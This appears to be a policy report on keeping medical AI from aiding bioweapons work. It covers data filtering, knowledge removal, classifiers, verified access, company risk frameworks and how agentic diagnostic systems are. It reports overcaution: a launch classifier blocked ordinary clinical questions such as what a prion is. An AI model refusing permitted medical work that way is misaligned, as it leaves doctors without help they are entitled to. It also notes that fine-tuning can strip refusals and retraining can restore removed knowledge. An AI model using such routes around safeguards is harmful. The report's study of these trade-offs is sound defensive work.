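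The classifier classifies each token using the words on both sides of it, so it can treat "virus" differently in an article about computers. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaces them. With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computation.

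The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Their biology scores dropped slightly, and the researchers saw no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. On common health questions, the filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food, while a filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

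Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training than when they began at the start. A developer who builds a medical model on an existing general one therefore can't get the full benefit by filtering only the medical text it adds. If Mayo Clinic's model starts from MAI-Thinking-1, most of the opportunity to filter came when Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1.

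### Steering knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

Filtering depends on good labels, and classifiers miss some hazardous text. Knowledge localisation tries to cope with this by training the model on the hazardous text but confining what it learns to a small, known part of the network, which the developer then deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach and tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After the deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.182 on hazardous-biology papers and by 0.032 on general educational text. A higher loss on a subject suggests that the model knows less about it.

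Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units, for the knowledge they wanted to remove. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole model reads but only the reserved part learns.
- On text known to be harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
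- On everything else, the whole model trains as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million tokens of Spanish deliberately left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it.

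They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. This experiment is the closest to what a medical system needs, because they also measured the effect on medicine, although only as part of an average with chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology than either of two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on those three related subjects. On the related subjects, the masked model did worse than the model filtered only for biology, which did worse than a model trained on everything. So removing biology reduced performance on related subjects even when the medical articles stayed in. Masking also reduced general knowledge by as much as losing about 5% of the training computation would.

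In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave each unwanted subject its own removable module. They trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One such model, with 800 million parameters, roughly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training compute.

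The method's advantage was clearest when the researchers hid half of the labels. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the modular model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, while a model trained with ordinary filtering matched one that had completed 85%. In small models, much of the skill at predicting any text comes from knowing the language in general, so 60% is a better removal than it may sound.

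| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | What they removed | Effect on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on hazardous biology | None apparent in school and college biology; virology and medical genetics left out of that check |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Information on weapons of mass destruction | No significant drop in chemistry and biology at the chosen setting, but a cost at stricter ones |
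| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | Medicine, including virology | Slight drop in biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia's biology articles | Worse on medicine, chemistry and environment combined |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology and three other subjects | No separate result for medicine |

### Why removing medicine is easier than keeping it

Rathi and Radford removed medicine and kept biology, whereas a medical system needs the reverse. It is encouraging that removing medicine only slightly damaged knowledge of biology, even though the two subjects share a large vocabulary. But medicine probably depends on biology more than biology depends on medicine. A person can learn how cells divide without knowing how to treat pneumonia, but a doctor who doesn't know what bacteria do will not understand pneumonia. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia result fits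 this view.

Rathi and Radford defined medicine to include virology, immunology and pathology as well as symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. Their filtered models therefore lost both the knowledge that might help a weapons maker and the knowledge a doctor needs to treat an infected patient. A developer of medical AI would have to separate the two within infectious disease, which this experiment did not attempt.

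Hazardous biology may be hard to separate from harmless biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* argues that the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so neither keywords nor broad cuts to a model's internal patterns will separate them. Its proposed method leaves the knowledge in the weights, marks it as hazardous and trains the model to refuse. Across five models, this suppressed answers to hazardous questions while keeping 93% of the original MMLU score. The method may work well as a safeguard, but the model keeps its dangerous ability.

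The same paper cites evidence that a model needs some exposure to hazardous material to refuse precisely. Rathi and Radford found the opposite. After the stricter token filtering, a model they trained to refuse medical questions did so twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. They suggest the task was easy because the model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But small filtered models were poor at telling infectious disease from neurology, and a model that has to help with measles while refusing questions about enhancing a virus needs to make that kind of fine distinction within medicine.

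A partial separation could still plausibly work. Several of WMDP's biology topics concern modifying viruses in a laboratory, which few doctors do. A filter aimed at laboratory methods could spare most clinical writing, although it would leave in the knowledge of disease that doctors and weapons makers both need.

Existing filters are cruder. O'Brien and colleagues include "pathogen" in their list of suspicious terms, and many harmless articles about infections contain that word and at least one other from the list. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Some of the harmless text it discarded was probably ordinary medicine. More precise classifiers would help, and O'Brien and colleagues consider building them a tractable engineering problem.

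### Limits that better filters would not remove

All these models are small or weak by current standards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 13 models that scored between 48.3% and 61% on a biology test on which experts scored 31%, according to SecureBio. None of the removal experiments started with a model of comparable ability. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, and Roland and colleagues saw the same up to five billion parameters, in runs that kept virology and removed the other subjects. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

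Several of the experiments also rely on loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss usually tracks ability, but a model may still give useful help after a modest rise in loss. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

A model can also use knowledge that someone supplies while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 hazardous-biology questions and gave their models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. This is a serious limit of filtering in medicine, where a useful product may search the research literature or read documents that a doctor uploads. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model might add little. That argument is weaker for novices, who may not find the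 right papers. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but in a hospital it might also stop them from using a legitimate paper about an outbreak.

Reasoning could restore some of what a filter removes. A model that understands general molecular biology and is good at working out why experiments fail might reconstruct a missing step from the knowledge it still has. None of these experiments measured this directly, and their models were too weak for a low score to rule it out. Rathi and Radford argue that the model would at least have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitoring systems more chance to detect it.

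If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model to restore the hazardous knowledge that the developer removed, though doing so takes effort.

### An evaluation that would show whether the two can be separated

A developer who claims to have removed hazardous biology from a medical model could support the claim by comparing it with an otherwise identical model that read everything:

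1. Train both models in the same way on the same amount of text, replacing whatever the filter removes with harmless material.
2. Give both the same medical training, but apply the filter to the medical text of the filtered model too.
3. Score both on general diagnosis, leaving out infections.
4. Score both on infectious-disease diagnosis, using cases of similar difficulty.
5. Score versions that do not refuse on a hazardous-biology test, and again after a fixed, modest amount of retraining.

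Accuracy on general diagnosis serves as a control. If it falls as much as accuracy on infectious-disease diagnosis, the filter has probably damaged the whole model. If only infectious-disease accuracy falls, the filter has removed something doctors need along with the hazard.

The developer should also repeat the comparison with stricter and looser filters, because a single setting may not show the trade-off. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. The hazardous-biology test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

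| Invented scores | Unfiltered model | Clean separation | Entanglement, strict filter | Entanglement, lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis | 80% | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Infectious-disease diagnosis | 78% | 77% | 61% | 76% |
| Hazardous biology | 70% | 28% | 28% | 60% |

If hazardous biology and medical skill separate cleanly, the filter removes 42 of the 45 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing, or about 93%, and infectious-disease diagnosis falls by no more than general diagnosis. If they are entangled, the strict filter removes just as much hazardous knowledge but lowers the infectious-disease score by 17 points, while the lenient filter keeps nearly all the medical skill but removes only 22% of the hazardous knowledge. If every setting between the two requires a similar trade-off, that filtering method can't separate the subjects, although a better one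 might.

The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. One possible standard would allow infectious-disease diagnosis to fall by at most two points more than general diagnosis, and require a hazard score within five points of random guessing both before and after the retraining. Measuring such a small medical loss takes many cases. If exactly one of the two models is right in 10% of cases, testing 1,000 cases would give a margin of error of about two points on the difference in their accuracy. Enforcing the two-point limit strictly would take several thousand cases.

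An average score across all infections could hide a loss of skill on anthrax, plague and botulism. These diseases are rare, but they are among those that doctors most need to recognise after a biological attack, and their names are likely to appear in the text that a filter removes. The developer should report results for them separately.

The hazard test also needs care. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A developer with a stronger model should add a troubleshooting test, since WMDP mainly measures factual knowledge. If the finished product can search the literature, evaluators should also repeat the hazard test with search connected.

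No published evaluation appears to report all three scores for both a filtered and an unfiltered model, though a developer may have run one privately. A first attempt need not be expensive, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds of model at almost the same size as the diagnostic model DxDirector. Researchers could give both the same diagnostic training and compare them. The released models are weaker than others of their size, so their scores on infectious disease might be too low to show whether filtering had caused a loss. If the unfiltered model did reasonably well and the filtered one did about as well, that would be the first direct evidence that a medical model can do without the hazardous biology.

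## Controlling who may ask and what the model answers

Nobody has shown that a developer can remove hazardous biology from a capable medical model without losing any of its medical knowledge. As long as the hazardous knowledge stays in the model, the developer has to control who may ask about it and what the model answers. These controls can stop a medical product from helping a weapons maker, but they also block some legitimate medical uses. Microsoft has a framework for biological risk, but its model card and technical report for MAI-Thinking-1 don't include a biological risk rating. The framework also doesn't require Microsoft to assess other companies' models, such as GPT-5, if it deploys them unchanged.

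### How the controls work

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining hazardous requests and, if well designed, penalising it for declining harmless ones. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 this way, using a single reward that penalised both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, weighted by potential harm. The model keeps its knowledge, and later training can undo the refusals.

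A classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads the user's question, the main model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it flags as hazardous. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model. The classifier can also catch a dangerous answer that the main model should have refused to give.

With verified access, developers relax the limits on the model's answers for people whose identity, employer and purpose they have checked. Logging lets staff review an account's questions and suspend the account if the pattern looks suspicious, even when each question looks harmless on its own. Researchers have found ways around safeguards like these, so developers use several together.

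### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted in some areas and went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The two products have the same knowledge of biology and differ only in the controls around them.

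When a classifier flags a biology question, Fable passes it to a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series. At launch this was Opus 4.8, which could not reason well enough to complete high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* explains that users see a message when the weaker model is answering, and that Fable can also be set to refuse outright.

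Anthropic blocks dual-use biology on Fable 5 for the general public and is opening it to people it has vetted. It does this because its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and because honest and hostile requests in biology often look the same (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom.

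Anthropic vets users through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By September 2026, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only American organisations could use Mythos. Scientists outside the programme lack a valuable tool for designing proteins. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 biological targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

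OpenAI uses verified access for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Research tier with the most capable versions and a Discovery tier with an older version and stricter monitoring. OpenAI reviews each organisation and its intended use, and the organisation's administrator must then turn the model on for approved staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate programme for vetted organisations, including developers of diagnostics, that use its general models for biology.

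GPT-Rosalind complicates Suleyman's argument that domain-specific systems are easier to contain. It is OpenAI's first domain-specific model series, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Specialisation made the model more useful to biologists, and OpenAI responded by restricting access to it more tightly than to its general models.

These programmes mainly serve researchers and companies. Doctors who want fuller answers about an unusual infection may not qualify, and they would be unlikely to apply during a case. Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to a clinical route. It supports vetted developers of diagnostics, early warning systems and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

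### When the controls block legitimate medicine

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the rate could be that low even if the safeguards blocked nearly every biology question. A hospital therefore needs the rate for clinical questions, and preferably a separate rate for questions about infections and poisoning.

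Researchers soon complained. Silicon Canals objected that a model marketed for scientific research would not explain what a prion is and instead passed the question to a weaker model. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, so a neurologist might ask about them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* also reported a backlash while Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery. Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false alarms and that approved biologists would be able to use Mythos.

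In August Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that define hazardous biology, described the harmless uses in more detail, consulted a range of experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions that Fable passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic said that users would notice the difference when asking about symptoms and laboratory results, which suggests that the first version had been blocking ordinary medical questions. It also said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

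The 85% figure does not show how often Fable still blocks a doctor's question. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the number of clinical questions in its test and how many Fable blocked. It would also have to report how many hazardous questions the new classifier misses, because a developer can reduce false alarms by blocking less. Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

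Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Doctors have little need for molecular design, but virology and toxicology overlap with the treatment of infectious disease and poisoning. Fable's usefulness in an emergency department will depend on how well the classifier distinguishes questions about treating a poisoned patient from other questions about poisons.

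Switching to a weaker model is better than refusing to answer, and Opus 5, which has since replaced Opus 4.8 for biology questions, is capable. But the switch is a bigger problem for a diagnostic product than for a chatbot, because a hospital that has validated one model may unknowingly rely on another. The switch is also most likely in infectious cases, where an error could endanger other people.

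### Why most blocked questions are harmless

Hazardous questions are so rare that even a very accurate classifier will block far more honest people than dangerous ones. In this invented example, users ask a health chatbot five million questions a day, five of which are hazardous. The classifier catches 95% of the hazardous questions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day it would produce these results:

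| | Hazardous questions | Legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 4.75 | About 5,000 |
| Answered | 0.25 | About 4,995,000 |

The classifier blocks about 1,000 legitimate questions for every hazardous one it catches, so a block is very weak evidence that the user means harm. The developer should therefore respond mildly, such as by handing the question to a weaker model, and should not suspend an account over one block.

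Having a person check every block would also be expensive. At five minutes each, checking 5,000 blocked questions a day would take about 417 hours, the work of more than 50 full-time reviewers. Looking for accounts with several blocks would take less work. If false blocks fell at random, a user who asked 20 legitimate questions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being blocked three or more times.

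A classifier that wrongly blocks some legitimate questions about pathogens will repeatedly flag infectious disease specialists, because they ask about pathogens all day. Account review will then flag these honest experts along with any attackers, unless the developer knows who the experts are. This is a good argument for verified access in medicine, even if the model would give everyone the same answers.

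The classifier also misses about 90 hazardous questions a year. Most would cause no harm, since one answer is far from enough to make a weapon. Still, a developer who advertises a 95% detection rate should explain what happens to the other 5%, including whether refusal training or account review would catch them.

### What a diagnostic product can do

A public chatbot has to accept almost any question, so its classifier must recognise every form of dangerous request. A diagnostic product can instead accept only requests that look like a patient's case.

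The designers of a medical AI product can replace the open text box with a form for age, symptoms, examination findings and test results. They can require clinicians to log in through the hospital and attach each request to a patient in their care. They can also limit the output to diagnoses from a standard list and tests that the hospital offers. A laboratory method for growing a virus is on neither list, so the product could not output one even if the underlying model had learned it.

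Wrongly blocked cases are also easier to manage. If the doctors in a hospital group submitted 5,000 cases a day and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, that would be about five cases, few enough for a person to review each one. Someone could still use a stolen or borrowed password, but the hospital can compare a suspicious request with the patient's record and ask the doctor about it.

These limits also make the product less helpful. Doctors want to know why the system suspects a disease, and many will want to ask follow-up questions in their own words. Allowing free text, whether the user or the model writes it, brings back some of the chatbot's problems. MAI-DxO already produces free text, because it writes its own questions to the patient or doctor. Microsoft could reduce the problem by having a classifier check that each output is a clinical question, which is much easier than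 judging whether a passage of biology is dangerous.

The planned Boston trial will also lack one of the protections, because patients themselves will interact with MAI-DxO. Microsoft can verify that they are patients, but it cannot assume that they have professional training or a licence they could lose.

A false block matters more in a diagnostic product than in a chatbot, because a doctor may be waiting to treat someone. Before buying, a hospital could run simulated cases of anthrax, plague, botulism and poisoning through the finished product and count how often it refuses or switches to another model. The hospital also needs a quick way for staff to overrule a block, and a record of which model produced each diagnosis.

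### Microsoft's framework for biological risk

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company revised in February 2026, sets out how it manages the most dangerous abilities of advanced models. One of the five it tracks is the ability to help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Microsoft rates the ability on four levels:

| Rating | Help the model gives with CBRN weapons |
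|---|---|
| Low | None, or only information that is already public |
| Medium | Some help to an existing expert with a known threat |
| High | Meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a general scientific education with a known one |
| Critical | Meaningful uplift to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |

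Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks. If the model shows frontier ability, evaluators test directly for the dangerous ability, using further training, better prompts and tools to try to bring it out. Microsoft may deploy a model rated High or Critical only after safeguards reduce its risk to Medium or Low. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk that far.

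These are serious commitments, and the instruction to test with further training is stronger than relying on refusals. However, the two companies may give similar risks different names. OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice, whereas Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes the barriers much lower for a low-skilled person. Whether these thresholds match depends on how much training a "novice" has, so anyone comparing models from both companies should read the definitions.

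Microsoft's screening suits general models better than the domain-limited medical systems Suleyman wants to build. Its benchmarks cover reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, autonomy and software engineering. A medical model could contain extensive knowledge of virology but score poorly on most of these, so Microsoft might never test it for biological danger. The company plans to screen for dangerous abilities more directly as the tests improve.

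### What Microsoft reported about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no biological test results and refers readers to the technical report for safety information. Microsoft is the model's provider, but the card's entry for the acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information".

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight kinds of harmful content. Other language models graded how often each model responded safely to highly sensitive requests and how often it answered harmless ones without refusing or hedging. MAI-Thinking-1 balanced the two better in five of the eight categories, and CBRN weapons were among the subjects where it gained most.

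That is a good result for refusal training, but it measures only what the model will answer. The team called tests of dangerous capability and uplift "out of scope for this release". Its own red-teamers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas but did not test the model's use of tools. The independent red-teamers focused on automated attacks, cyber misuse, mental health and languages other than English. None of these tests shows how much the model could help with biological weapons work if someone removed its refusals.

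The grading also favours answering, because graders used a default standard that penalised hedging and unwarranted refusal when a request seemed harmless or its status was unclear. Many requests in dual-use biology have an unclear purpose, and Anthropic's classifier for Fable blocks them. Microsoft's approach will annoy fewer doctors, and it may be safe if the model knows little that would help an attacker. However, the capability tests that would show how much it knows are missing.

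For each release, Microsoft plots the candidate versions' safety against their refusal rates and usefulness, then sets the safety threshold they must meet according to what is currently achievable. This helps the team avoid releasing a model that is worse than it needs to be, but it does not show that the best achievable version is safe enough. Showing that requires a fixed standard, such as the framework's four levels.

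Microsoft may not have had to apply the framework to this model. It screens models that fall under laws on frontier AI, and EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. For MAI-Thinking-1, with about 35 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that taught the model to reason, would add to this figure and could raise it above 10²⁵.

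Microsoft may also have screened the model and found no reason to go further. Either explanation would be respectable, but a buyer can't tell which is true. Microsoft has promised in the framework to publish risk classifications and relevant evaluations, and for MAI-Thinking-1 the following are missing from the card and the technical report:

- a rating on the framework's CBRN scale, or a statement that the framework did not apply
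- scores on tests of hazardous biology, from a version that does not refuse
- any measurement of uplift

If Mayo Clinic's model is built on MAI-Thinking-1, these gaps will carry over to a medical product unless somebody runs the tests first.

### Who is responsible for another company's model

MAI-DxO's published results come from models that Microsoft did not make. Under the framework, Microsoft screens another company's model only after fine-tuning it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, nearly half of what MAI-Thinking-1 used in training before reinforcement learning. MAI-DxO involves no fine-tuning, so it falls far below the threshold.

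Building software around a model does not trigger an assessment at Microsoft. This is odd, because Microsoft recognises that such software can make a model more capable. Its evaluators are supposed to try multi-agent arrangements when they look for a model's full abilities, and MAI-DxO's panel of virtual doctors is such an arrangement.

The fine-tuning rule has a similar weakness. A third of the computation used to train MAI-Thinking-1 would be enough for about 11 trillion tokens of further training, far more than a medical project is likely to use. Yet fine-tuning on a handful of examples can undo most of a model's refusals. If Microsoft had already fully assessed the base model, significant fine-tuning could prompt a new assessment. Otherwise, a developer could specialise a model for medicine and weaken its safeguards while staying far below the limit.

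Microsoft's general responsible AI programme, which includes monitoring for abuse, applies to everything it deploys. But when Microsoft deploys another company's model unchanged, it relies mainly on that company's tests and refusal training to guard against biological danger. This is reasonable up to a point. OpenAI, for example, knows GPT-5 better than Microsoft does, and has published far more about how GPT-5 handles biology than Microsoft has about how MAI-Thinking-1 does.

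The original developer is less able to notice misuse inside someone else's product. Anthropic plans to let business customers who use Fable 5.1 through Microsoft's Azure cloud keep their own logs. These customers would also do any human review by default. This solves a privacy problem for a hospital, because patients' details would stay in storage that it controls. But hospital staff who review logs usually look for people snooping on patients' records, and few would recognise the early stages of weapons work.

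If a medical product ran on Fable in this way, Anthropic would supply the classifier, Microsoft would host the model and the hospital would review the logs. Each could assume that another was watching for misuse. If Microsoft sells the finished product, it should be responsible for it, because it chooses the model, writes the orchestrator and decides who gets access. The contract should still name who retests the product when the model changes, who reviews blocked requests, who can suspend an account and who must warn the others after an incident.

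OpenAI has avoided the question for its specialist biology models by keeping them out of such products. Customers may use GPT-Rosalind for internal research but may not build it into anything they offer to outside users. Under those terms, Microsoft could not sell hospitals a version of MAI-DxO that ran on it.

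## Judging how far a diagnostic system acts as an agent

A medical system may make many decisions for itself even when its developer controls who uses it and what it answers. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests and decides when it has seen enough, so within a single case it is an agent. That label is of little use to a hospital, because much simpler programs have qualified as agents for decades. Nori and colleagues trace automated sequential diagnosis back to a program for kidney disease that Gorry and Barnett described in 1968, which seems very unlikely to have escaped anyone's control. A hospital needs to know how long a system pursues its goal, what it can do along the way and how much of that affects real patients.

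### When a test is worth ordering

In the formal account of diagnosis, the patient has a disease that the doctor cannot observe directly. The doctor's belief about it is a list of possible diseases with probabilities that add up to one. At every step, the doctor can ask a question, order a test, or stop and give a diagnosis. Questions and tests have a price, and a wrong diagnosis incurs a loss. Both are usually measured in money, though they also stand for pain, delay and harm.

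After each answer, the doctor updates the belief using Bayes' rule. The doctor multiplies each disease's probability by the chance that the disease would produce that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Expected loss is the chance that the best available diagnosis is wrong, multiplied by the cost of being wrong. A test is worth ordering when:

*expected loss now − average expected loss after the result > price of the test*

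The average weights each possible result by its probability. For example, suppose a patient has disease A with probability 0.6 or disease B with probability 0.4, and a wrong diagnosis costs $10,000. A doctor who stops now should diagnose A. That diagnosis has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is $4,000.

A $300 test for B has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it is positive in 90% of patients who have B. Its specificity is 0.8, so it is negative in 80% of patients who don't. With a 0.4 probability of B before the test, the probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Patients with B account for 0.36 of that, so a patient who tests positive has B with probability 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

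| Result | Probability of this result | Chance of B afterwards | Best diagnosis | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.48 | 75% | B | $2,500 |
| Negative | 0.52 | About 8% | A | About $770 |

The average expected loss after the test is $1,600. The test therefore saves $2,400 in expected loss and is worth $2,100 after subtracting its price.

A test is worth its price only if at least one result would change the diagnosis. If the initial probability of B had been 10%, a positive result would raise it to only about 33%. The doctor would diagnose A whatever the result, so the $300 would be wasted. With these numbers, the test is worth ordering only when the initial probability of B is between about 21% and 86%.

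That range also determines the next step. Suppose the doctor could order a second $300 test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. After a positive first result, the probability of B is 75%, and the second test would be worth $950 more than its price. After a negative result, the probability of B is about 8%, so the doctor should stop. The right action depends on the earlier result, so a fixed list of tests wastes money.

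This rule evaluates only the next step. Some tests are useful only in combination with others, such as a scan that shows where to take a biopsy. The full solution would compare stopping now with every possible sequence of questions and tests. There are far too many sequences to check, so practical systems have to approximate. For example, a laboratory that offers 250 blood tests allows more than 900 billion ordered sequences of five.

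Nori and colleagues write that the older programs reached expert level in several fields, including pathology and trauma care. The programs did not spread widely, partly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. A language model has absorbed much of that information from text, so MAI-DxO does not need experts to supply it, but its probabilities are harder to check.

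### How the virtual panel approximates the calculation

In MAI-DxO, one model plays five doctors, who correspond fairly well to the parts of the formal account. Dr Hypothesis's ranking of three diseases is a shortened form of the belief, and Dr Test-Chooser and Dr Stewardship weigh the value of each test against its price. Dr Challenger and Dr Checklist guard against mistakes that the formula excludes by assumption.

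For example, the preprint includes a transcript of MAI-DxO working through the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. Nori and colleagues ran the system on 26 June 2025, the day the New England Journal of Medicine published the case. The panel asked three rounds of five questions before ordering any tests. At that point, its leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause this kind of thickening, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, in which abnormal immune cells build up in the tissues, and then lymphoma.

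The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4 because it was cheap and a high level would strongly support the leading diagnosis, IgG4-related disease. The level was normal, so that diagnosis fell to third place and Erdheim-Chester disease rose to first. The panel then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the biopsy tissue. Dr Challenger noted that signs of lymphoma in the biopsy would overturn the new leading diagnosis.

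This is clearly sequential decision-making, and a doctor could follow the reasoning. But the panel's summaries contain only rankings and short arguments, with no figures for the probabilities or for the harm of a wrong diagnosis. The panel reacted sensibly to the information it received, but the gatekeeper had invented the IgG4 result, the turning point of the case, because the published version did not include one.

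The Chinese technology column 字母榜 describes another example from the Science paper in detail in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, skin that bruised easily, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and attributed the symptoms to several causes, missing the right one.

MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums and lost teeth with a previous gastric bypass, which can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and a diet with very little fruit. The panel considered scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, and a blood test for the vitamin confirmed the diagnosis.

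The formula alone would not have solved this case, because it can compare tests only for diseases already on the list. A vitamin C test has no value to a doctor who has not thought of scurvy. GPT-5 probably chose reasonable tests for the diseases it was considering. Adding scurvy to the list took broad medical knowledge, and the panel's procedure gave the model more chances to use that knowledge. Dr Challenger's job is to ask what the leading diagnosis fails to explain, such as bleeding gums when the leading diagnosis is a nerve disorder.

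A single illustrative case can't show how often this happens. Across all the journal cases, the panel removed only about a fifth of GPT-5's errors.

Nori and colleagues examined similar failures in o3, the model they used for most of the preprint. Working alone, it ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, but it did not compare how much each test would reduce its uncertainty relative to the cost. In the first round of the hand sanitiser case, Dr Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning inside the hospital, based on when the symptoms began.

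MAI-DxO stops testing and commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold, whereas under the formal account it would continue as long as some test was worth its price. In the worked example, a system with a threshold of 70% would stop after the first positive result and forgo a second test worth $950. A threshold also does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Being 90% sure is enough to diagnose a cold, but far too little if the alternative is meningitis. SDBench does not test for this because it counts every wrong diagnosis equally.

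### Grading the system as an agent

Researchers who classify AI agents increasingly use several scales instead of one label. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) uses four: autonomy, power to affect the surroundings, complexity of goals, and the range of fields in which the agent can work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operating the system to only observing it. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a developer can give a very capable model little freedom or a weak one a great deal.

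The table compares MAI-DxO, as Microsoft tested it, with a general agent that can use a computer with few restrictions. It covers the six dimensions that matter most for a diagnostic system.

| Dimension | MAI-DxO in the benchmark | General agent with a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit | Strong within a case, towards one fixed goal | Strong, towards whatever goal a user sets |
| Length of task | Short: several rounds of questions and tests | Hours or longer |
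| Range of actions | Three kinds, two of them open-ended in wording | Very wide, including writing and running new software |
| Real side effects | None | Changes files, sends messages, may spend money |
| Memory between cases | None described | Often keeps notes and files from earlier tasks |
| Changing itself or gaining resources | No means of doing either | Possible if it can edit its own instructions or rent computers |

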